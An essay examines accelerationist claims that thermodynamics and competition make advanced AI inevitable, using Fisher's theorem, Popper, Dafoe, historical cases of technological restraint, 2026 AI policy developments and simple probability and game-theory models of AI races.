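England's equation is about energy and heat. Verdon and Bayeslord extend it from molecules to markets by substituting utility for energy. In their version, living matter extracts "energy and utility", and companies compete to provide utility. Markets reward usefulness, at least to people with money, but nobody can measure usefulness in joules. If two bakeries sell the same loaf and one needs half as much gas, it has lower costs and will probably win customers from the other, so competition favours the bakery that turns less free energy into heat.

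A defender could reply that the bakery will spend its savings on more ovens, or that its customers will spend theirs on flights. Sometimes they will, but how far energy use bounces back after a gain in efficiency is a question of economics rather than thermodynamics.

Verdon's newer version has a similar gap. He cites Friston to connect persistence with capturing free energy, but Friston's variational free energy isn't energy that can do work. Capturing free energy is also neither necessary for persistence, since a granite boulder lasts for millions of years without capturing any fuel, nor sufficient, since a candle flame uses up its wax in an evening.

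### What Fisher proved

Verdon and Bayeslord base their case for competition on Fisher's fundamental theorem. As they state it, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that such a claim holds only under very restrictive conditions. As in the Price equation, the change has two parts:

d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ(d*p*ᵢ/d*t*)*f*ᵢ + Σ*p*ᵢ(d*f*ᵢ/d*t*).

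Here *p*ᵢ is a variant's share of the population and *f*ᵢ is its fitness, measured as a growth rate. The first sum is the effect of selection, which equals the variance in fitness. The second is the effect of changes in the variants' own fitness, which can occur, for instance, when their competitors improve. It is zero only in special cases, such as when each variant's fitness is constant.

*Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that if we count copies per generation instead, the first part is the variance divided by the average. In the earlier example of AI assistants that leave one or three copies, the variance is 1 and the average is 2, so the average rises by 0.5, to 2.5.

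Fisher knew about the second part, which he called the deterioration of the environment. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes his view that, across the living world, this deterioration should roughly cancel the gains from selection, partly because a species' enemies evolve too. According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026), Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

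*The purpose of adaptation* describes a case in which selection favours selfish individuals and average fitness falls. The same could happen to a fishing fleet. Suppose half the boats on a lake have ordinary nets, and their owners earn enough to run 1.5 boats next year for each one they have now. The other half have fine nets, which also catch young fish, and their owners can run 2.5, so the average is 2.

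Next year 62.5% of the boats have fine nets. If catches stayed the same, the average would rise to 2.125, as the theorem implies. But if each extra percentage point of fine nets lowers every boat's figure by 0.03, because fewer fish survive to breed, everyone's figure drops by 0.375 and the average falls to 1.75. On the same assumptions, a ban on fine nets would remove all the variance in fitness and eventually give every owner a figure of 3, leaving everyone better off.

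Variance can also raise average fitness quickly without any firm growing faster. Suppose 100 equally large firms double in size every year. Their average fitness is 2 and the variance is zero. If another 100 firms join them and all go bust within the year, the average drops to 1 and the variance rises to 1. The theorem then correctly predicts that the average will rise rapidly, back to 2.

Baez concludes that variance in fitness brings change, but not necessarily progress. On Manifold, Verdon came closer to this when he said that variance limits how fast anything can move through a "fitness landscape". But moving faster helps only if the direction is right, and the changes in the fishing fleet were leading to a lake with no fish.

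Competition also uses up variety. Once one kind of firm has taken over a market, selection has no variance between kinds left to act on. If variance is what matters, the theorem supports breaking up monopolies at least as well as it supports deregulation.

Frank sees some merit in studying selection separately, as a physicist might study gravity apart from the actual path of a falling body, which also depends on friction and where the body started. On that reading, the theorem describes a tendency. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) adds that total evolutionary change depends at least as much on changes in the environment as on selection. An accelerationist arguing against a particular regulation would have to show how it affects both selection and the environment.

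### Favoured, but how probable?

Even if the universe favours futures that use a lot of energy as strongly as Verdon and Bayeslord think, this only makes them more likely than other futures, and they could still be unlikely. For example, if one future has a one-in-a-million chance, a future that is a thousand times as likely still has only a 0.1% chance.

They don't give a date either. They expect central control to fail on "sufficiently long timescales". Verdon said in 2026 that things tend to get better on a sufficient timescale, with occasional fluctuations, but a fluctuation could last longer than the lifetime of anyone now alive.

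Long timescales may even favour the opposite outcome, because extinction is permanent. A civilisation with a 1% chance of dying out each century has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. Verdon replies that growth reduces the danger, for example by giving people the means to deflect asteroids. It might, but new technology can also create dangers, and we can't determine from the second law which effect is larger.

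### Would an unconscious superintelligence lose?

Someone happy for machines to inherit the universe might still worry that the machines would feel nothing. Verdon and Bayeslord see no need to, because they think such "zombie" intelligence would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious kinds.

They also suggest that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. If so, an unconscious superintelligence couldn't exist, and conscious ones would have no unconscious rivals to outcompete.

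To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how much energy two systems with the same abilities, one conscious and one not, use for the same work. There is no agreed way to tell which system is conscious. If consciousness doesn't affect what a system does or how much energy it needs, competition can't favour it, and if it requires extra computation, the non-conscious system has the advantage.

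Verdon points out that very clever people run on about 20 watts, while a leading AI model needs far more. We can't infer consciousness from this difference in efficiency, since a pocket calculator multiplies with much less energy than a person does and presumably feels nothing. Verdon also hopes to get 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt from new chips. If he succeeds, the brain could lose much of its advantage, but we would know no more about whether the chips were conscious.

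### From what happens to what people should do

Even if physics favoured larger and smarter civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should help bring them about. As the philosopher David Hume observed, facts about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gave the example of a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

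Verdon's reply, as he told Hsu, is that people don't have the power to stop progress, and that anyone who refuses to "accelerate or die" will fade out. If he is right, trying to stop AI for ever is a waste of effort, but that is not a reason to speed it up. Doctors try to postpone death even though everyone dies eventually.

Verdon also wants to measure what is good by the capture of free energy instead of by pleasure and pain. He argues that pain is only a "biased and noisy" estimate of our chances of persisting, so we should aim at persistence itself. This may explain why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't show that persistence is all that matters. By his measure, giving morphine to a dying patient would be worthless if it didn't prolong the patient's life. Verdon also urges people not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. That is a decent aim, but he didn't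 derive it from thermodynamics, since he says himself that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics.

It is also odd to campaign for something inevitable. Verdon says that accelerationists "won" the argument over AI policy, at least for now, and that the outcomes would have been pretty bad without them. He could reconcile this with inevitability by saying that advanced AI will arrive sooner or later, and that people can affect only how soon and on what terms. But many supporters of a pause could agree with that, since they are asking for a delay. The evidence on how long a delay could last comes from the history of attempts to restrain technologies, not from physics.

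He also believes in "hyperstition", meaning that people who expect an outcome help to bring it about, and he warns pessimists that they are making an AI catastrophe more likely. This makes the tension worse, because if the future depends on what people believe, it isn't inevitable. The idea also makes optimism hard to refute, since optimists can take the credit if AI goes well and blame the pessimists if it goes badly.

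### The case without thermodynamics

Accelerationists have a better argument that doesn't depend on physics. Nobody knows in advance which inventions will work. Many independent groups will try more of them than one planning office would, and others can copy the successes and drop the failures. A central authority knows only a fraction of what is happening. It also attracts people who want power, and if they capture it, they control everything. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in 1945, that prices reflect knowledge no planner could collect.

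If each group has a 5% chance of success, a single group will probably fail, but twenty independent groups have a 64% chance of at least one success.

The same calculation applies to accidents. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, twenty attempts have an 18% chance of causing at least one. The case for decentralised experiment is very strong where failures stay local, as when a restaurant fails and the owner loses money but the town still has its other restaurants. It is much weaker where one group's failure could kill people everywhere. Accelerationists and their critics disagree largely about which kind of failure to expect from advanced AI.

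Hsu suggested to Verdon that critics would accept as much variance as they could get if the risk of a terrible outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because removing the extremes also removes the breakthroughs. Drug trials suggest that it is possible, at least in part. Companies may invent whatever compounds they like, but they have to test them on small groups before selling them to millions. This delays good drugs as well as bad ones, and the delay may sometimes cause more deaths than it prevents, but companies can still try very different compounds.

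East and West Germany started with the same language and similar industries, but by 1989 the West, with its competing firms, was far richer. This is strong evidence against planning a whole economy centrally, but much weaker evidence against regulating one dangerous technology, since West Germany also regulated medicines and nuclear power. Central coordination has also had successes, such as the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox.

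Verdon has moved some way towards his critics. Later in the same podcast episode, he said he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. In his view, only a little information reaches the top, so only a little control should come back down, as when the US Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He still thinks no regulation of AI is best for now. The remaining disagreement is about how much control to have, which researchers could study by comparing the number of inventions and accidents in places with different rules.

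However, free competition might not stay decentralised, as Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AI developers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's size to its rivals' stays constant, but that ratio increases if growth rates rise with size. Suppose one company starts 10% larger than another, and each company's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the leader has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold, and the leader is eleven times as large.

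Buterin supports "d/acc", a more careful kind of acceleration that aims to prevent concentrated power and loss of control. In the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), he and Verdon debated whether anyone can steer acceleration. Measuring how the gap between leading and following AI developers changes over time would help show whether unregulated competition is compatible with the widely shared AI Verdon wants.

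### Three worlds

Imagine three planets, each with a civilisation like ours. The first builds a superintelligence, which surrounds the local star with solar panels. The second bans superintelligence and lives quietly on sunlight for a million years. The third destroys itself in a nuclear war.

An accelerationist could explain all three planets. The first followed the thermodynamic bias. The second turns sunlight into heat in an unusually durable way, or it is a fluctuation that will eventually end. The third released a huge amount of energy very quickly, and natural selection removed a civilisation that had adapted badly. All three also obey the second law, as every physical process does.

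These endings could support the principle only if its defenders had given each one a probability beforehand. Suppose they said that 90% of such civilisations end up like the first, and a rival said 30%. One planet of the first kind would then favour the accelerationists by three to one, while one that ended in either of the other ways would favour the rival by seven to one. "Accelerate or die" is partly a prediction, since it implies that the second planet's civilisation will die out, but Verdon would have to say by when.

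The only civilisation we can observe is our own, and we don't yet know how it will turn out. Astronomers have looked for others by their heat, since a civilisation that captured most of its star's light would still have to give off an infrared glow, but they haven't confirmed a case. That may count slightly against the idea that physics strongly favours such civilisations, or it may just mean that life rarely starts.

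### A test using energy

Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, so his argument could produce a numerical prediction. One version is that societies use more energy per unit of economic output as they become richer and more technically advanced. The opposite has happened since 1970. The world's energy use has roughly tripled while its output, after inflation, has grown about fivefold, so energy use per unit of output has fallen by around two fifths.

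The rise in total energy use hardly favours the thermodynamic explanation over the ordinary one, even if, as a defender might say, only the total matters. A growing population that wants heating, transport and manufactured goods would use more energy anyway.

The prediction also does badly on a harder test, energy use per person in rich countries. Americans use about a fifth less energy each than they did in the late 1970s, although output per person has roughly doubled. Part of the fall is due to imports, because other countries use the energy needed to make them.

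Verdon's latest formula makes it harder to say what would count as failure. He calls civilisation's total intelligence the ultimate good, and calculates it by multiplying watts by intelligence per watt. Suppose chips become 10,000 times as efficient and the world halves its energy use, in computing as well as elsewhere. Total intelligence from computers then rises 5,000-fold while energy capture, his measure of progress, falls by half, so an accelerationist could count the result as a success or a failure.

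For a fair test, accelerationists would have to choose one measure now. They might predict that by 2040 energy use per person in the United States will exceed both its 1970s peak and the level economists would forecast from incomes and prices alone. If it stayed below that peak while AI kept improving, the prediction would have failed in one of the countries where AI is most advanced.

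## From strong pressure to inevitability

Leave physics aside and suppose only that competition between companies and between states pushes hard towards more capable AI. Few people on any side would deny that. Even so, a strong pressure makes an outcome inevitable only if three further claims are true:

- No stable counter-pressure: nothing pushes back hard enough for long enough. The sea presses on Dutch dykes all the time, yet land below sea level has mostly stayed dry for centuries because people keep repairing them.
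- No feasible coordination: people who want a different outcome can't act together. A dyke is useless if one farmer neglects his stretch, so the medieval Dutch set up water boards that could make every farmer contribute.
- No dependence on the path taken: early events don't affect where things end up. Two raindrops that land a metre apart on a ridge in the Rocky Mountains can end up in different oceans.

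A writer who shows only that the pressure is strong has established a tendency claim.

### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws towards a fixed destination. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces his example of a breaking thread. To explain why the thread broke, we need both a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a starting condition (somebody hung two pounds on this one). We can't tell from the law alone whether a particular thread will break.

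A trend is a pattern in what has happened so far, and it lasts only as long as the conditions it depends on. Marx described a trend for the means of production, such as factories and machines, to accumulate. Popper replied that we should hardly expect this accumulation to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought anyone who believes in a trend should keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear, and he called the failure to do so a "poverty of imagination".

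Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a trend despite its name. It has depended on companies being willing to pay for ever more expensive factories. Progress in AI similarly depends on chips, electricity, investors, and governments that allow it.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries and no society can predict scientifically what it will discover. This proves less than he thought, because people can sometimes predict an invention without knowing its design. In 1850 nobody could have drawn Bell's telephone, but a sensible person could have bet that someone would eventually send speech down a telegraph wire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports a broader objection from Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible.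 An inevitability claim could still be true, but its defenders have to show that the conditions behind the trend will last whatever people do.

### How free choices can lead to a fixed result

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition could explain why some conditions might last. Many historians of technology had dismissed technological determinism because, when they looked closely at an invention, they found people with different ideas arguing and making choices. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled the saying that technology doesn't force us to do anything and merely opens a door, and he replied that military and economic competition forces us through it.

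Suppose twenty tribes live on a plain and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to make iron swords. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If even one tribe makes swords, its neighbours have to copy it or lose their land. So there is an 88% chance that swords will spread across the plain, even though each tribe, left alone, would probably have refused. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that every tribe had wanted swords.

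Farming may be a real example. Dafoe mentions evidence that the typical person's health and welfare fell for a long time after people took it up. But farmland supports more people than hunting grounds of the same size, so foragers risked being outnumbered.

The account holds only if the technology gives its users an advantage over their rivals, the groups are in contact, and those that fall behind lose people or resources. If mountains separated the tribes, some could do without swords forever. In a league that attacked any member that forged a sword, the first tribe to do so would lose more from the attack than it gained in land. Hendrycks's premise about competition amounts to a forecast that no such league will form for AI.

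Dafoe also thinks that determinism works best on a large scale. It can explain why coal power came before nuclear power but not why bicycles look as they do. He suspects that people often exaggerate how much depends on the path taken. Household refrigerators may be an example. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, they run on electric motors rather than gas because of the electricity industry's influence decades ago. Families would have had a working refrigerator either way, so little depended on that detail. With AI, the details include who controls the systems and how safe they are.

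### The case that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the fullest case for inevitability. These are the founders of Mechanize who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable. Their company works on automating jobs, so the conclusion suits them. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The argument goes roughly as follows:

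1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people want.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one.
3. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar technologies, because there is often only one efficient solution.
4. People can hold back a technology that has good substitutes or slow benefits, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.
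5. AI that can replace workers entirely will offer such advantages, so somebody will build it.

For step 2, they point out that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. For step 3, they compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who met them in 1519. After more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, nobles, tax officials and standing armies.

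The twin inventions are strong evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, Gray would probably have supplied the telephone. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone. We would expect just as many twin inventions whether or not governments could stop a technology by acting together, so the likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1.

The Aztec comparison holds only for broad features of society. The Aztecs had no guns, iron tools or carts, and those differences helped decide who would rule Mexico. Someone who had correctly predicted that both societies would have armies could not have predicted from that alone which would win.

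Step 4 matters most for AI. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the policy collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

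Nuclear weapons are a less convincing example of inevitability than they seem. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Today nine do, many others could build them but have not, and South Africa dismantled its own. Restraint came too late to prevent the first bomb, but it has greatly limited how many countries have built one since.

Step 4 can also become circular, as "survival of the fittest" did. If we call an advantage overwhelming only when nobody gave it up, no technology that people held back from can count against the claim. The reply about cloning also needs a time limit, because Barnett and colleagues don't say how many generations without cloning would change their minds.

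In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago, the co-founder of an AI company, rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. A civilisation that did so could choose its path through the possible inventions. This is only a possibility, but a claim of inevitability has to rule it out, and the failures of nineteenth-century customs officers are not enough to do that.

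### Technologies that people held back

A research group called AI Impacts has studied cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three of them:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
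| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives | Medical ethics, which review boards enforced |

Some of these counter-pressures sustain themselves. Countries that built few reactors learned little about building them cheaply, so reactors stayed expensive. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. Regulators also have a lasting reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

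Other counter-pressures are fragile. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness in its evidence, that the people who could have used these technologies might not have kept much of the value. An earlier covid vaccine would have saved lives, but Pfizer might not have sold more doses. The real financial incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies probably expect to keep a larger share of the value they create.

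Two other differences make AI harder to restrain than nuclear power. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Nuclear waste increases roughly in proportion to the number of power stations, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, limiting AI as successfully as governments have limited nuclear power would not be enough.

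*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses the same three cases to argue that existing institutions can achieve long pauses. It adds that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Rivals had been the first to take the step Dafoe describes, but other countries did not have to follow them.

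### How each side chose its examples

Suppose governments have made 50 serious attempts to restrain a tempting technology, and 35 failed. A determinist could write an essay about six of the failures, and an opponent could write one about six of the successes. Both essays would show that such cases exist, but readers couldn't work out the 30% success rate from either.

Both real lists have this problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases of restraint by brainstorming and asking around, so its list can't show how often restraint fails. Barnett and colleagues mostly picked cases where restraint failed, and discussed nuclear power and cloning only to explain them away.

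The lists may also undercount restraint, because an idea that everyone decided not to pursue may leave no papers, while an invention that two people made leaves two sets. That omission favours the determinists, but people may also make the opposite error and mistake a lack of demand for restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes airships among the cases it has yet to investigate, and passengers may have preferred aeroplanes. Any case of restraint is also provisional, since somebody could still clone a person, for example.

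A fairer study would start with every technology that a major government tried to restrict in the twentieth century. Experts who didn't know the outcomes would rate how large each technology's advantages looked at the time, how soon they were expected, whether it had substitutes and how easily inspectors could detect it. Researchers would then check how long each restriction lasted. If Barnett and colleagues are right, nearly all restrictions on the technologies rated as having the largest advantages and fewest substitutes should have collapsed.

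### 2026 as a test in progress

In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. The blogger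 Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that "competitive pressures" as an explanation is oversimplified but not wrong.

A determinist should have expected this decision, and so should anyone who thinks that companies could slow down together but not alone. If the determinist gave it a 90% chance and the other person 75%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the decision is only weak evidence for determinism. It counts strongly against the view that a company's good intentions are enough.

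Later in the year, several moves went in the other direction. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

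We would expect companies that can't risk stopping alone to ask for rules that bind everyone, so both documents fit the view that coordination is feasible. But asking is easy, and a determinist can accept that people will ask and still predict that they will fail.

The White House accord of September 2026 went further, because companies signed it. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company can hire an auditor without delaying anything. A determinist would expect companies to sign agreements like this, which require little of them.

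Export controls have legal force. Since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Such a delay would show that governments can slow AI by controlling a scarce input, but not that rivals can cooperate, since competing countries would be expected to hold each other back. Barnett and colleagues would expect smugglers and substitutes to defeat the rule, as they defeated Britain's.

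None of this yet separates the two views very well. A better test is whether a binding rule makes a leading American company delay a valuable model, and whether its closest rivals wait too. Someone who thinks coordination is feasible might give a 50% chance that both happen by the end of 2028, while a determinist might give 5%. With those estimates, the result would favour coordination by ten to one if both happened, and determinism by about two to one if they didn't. Barnett and colleagues' claim is compatible with either result, because they allow that people can delay a technology. To make it testable, they would have to say how long a delay would refute it.

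### How small chances add up

One argument for inevitability needs no strong pressure at all. If an event can't be undone and has some chance of happening every year, it seems bound to happen eventually. With a yearly chance *p*, the probability that it has happened within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody releases an AI system nobody can control. The first column of figures in the table shows what happens if that chance stays the same. In the second, it falls by a twentieth of its value every year, as people learn from near-misses and improve their safeguards. In the third, it falls more and more slowly, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 51, then 1 in 52, and so on.

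| Years | Stays at 2% | Falls by a twentieth each year | 1 in 50, 1 in 51, 1 in 52 … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 31% | 51% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 33% | 95% |

If the yearly chance stays constant, the event is almost certain in the long run. A falling chance prevents this only if the yearly chances, added together for ever, come to a finite total. In the second case they add up to 0.4, so the probability of the event never rises above about 33%, however long we wait. In the third case the chance also falls, but the total grows without limit, so the event is still almost certain in the long run.

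The first ten years look much the same in all three cases, so we could hardly tell from a decade of experience which one we were in. We would need evidence about whatever drives the yearly chance, such as whether developers fix the causes of accidents.

Another irreversible event might also come first. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of the uncontrollable release and a 3% chance that countries set up permanent safeguards that would prevent it. If both chances stay constant and the two events can't happen in the same year, the release comes first only 40% of the time (2 ÷ 5), although either event would look inevitable if considered alone.

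### Expecting a race

Whether rivals can coordinate depends partly on what they expect of one another. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to pace their work or race. If both pace, each gains 10 points. A company that paces while its rival races gains nothing, and a company that races gains 6 whatever the other does. A company should then expect to gain more by pacing if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pace.

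If both put that chance at 70%, both pace. If an essay then convinces them that the race is unstoppable, and their estimates drop to 50%, pacing is worth only 5 on average, so both race. The essay's prediction comes true, but the companies would have paced if they hadn't read it. Verdon's claim that slowing down is futile could have the same effect.

In other situations, beliefs make no difference. If a company could gain 12 points by racing while its rival paced, racing would be better whatever it expected the rival to do. Only a change in the rewards would help, such as a law that took 7 points from any company that raced, which would make pacing better whatever the rival did.

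The history of OpenAI may be a real case of the first kind. Sam Altman argued that if OpenAI didn't race towards superintelligence, Google or China would, according to Wink's notes in *Moravec's Paradox* on *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao concludes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". A Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received over a billion dollars for a project with no clear purpose. On this view, OpenAI helped to start the race it said it had to win. But Google had bought DeepMind almost two years before OpenAI was founded, so a slower race might have happened anyway.

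It would help to know which kind of situation AI companies are in now. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). If they meant it, each would rather slow down together than race, and the obstacle is mainly trust. Outside inspectors could then help a lot, even without fines, by showing each company whether its rivals were really slowing down. If companies still raced when inspections showed that their rivals had slowed down, trust was not the main obstacle.
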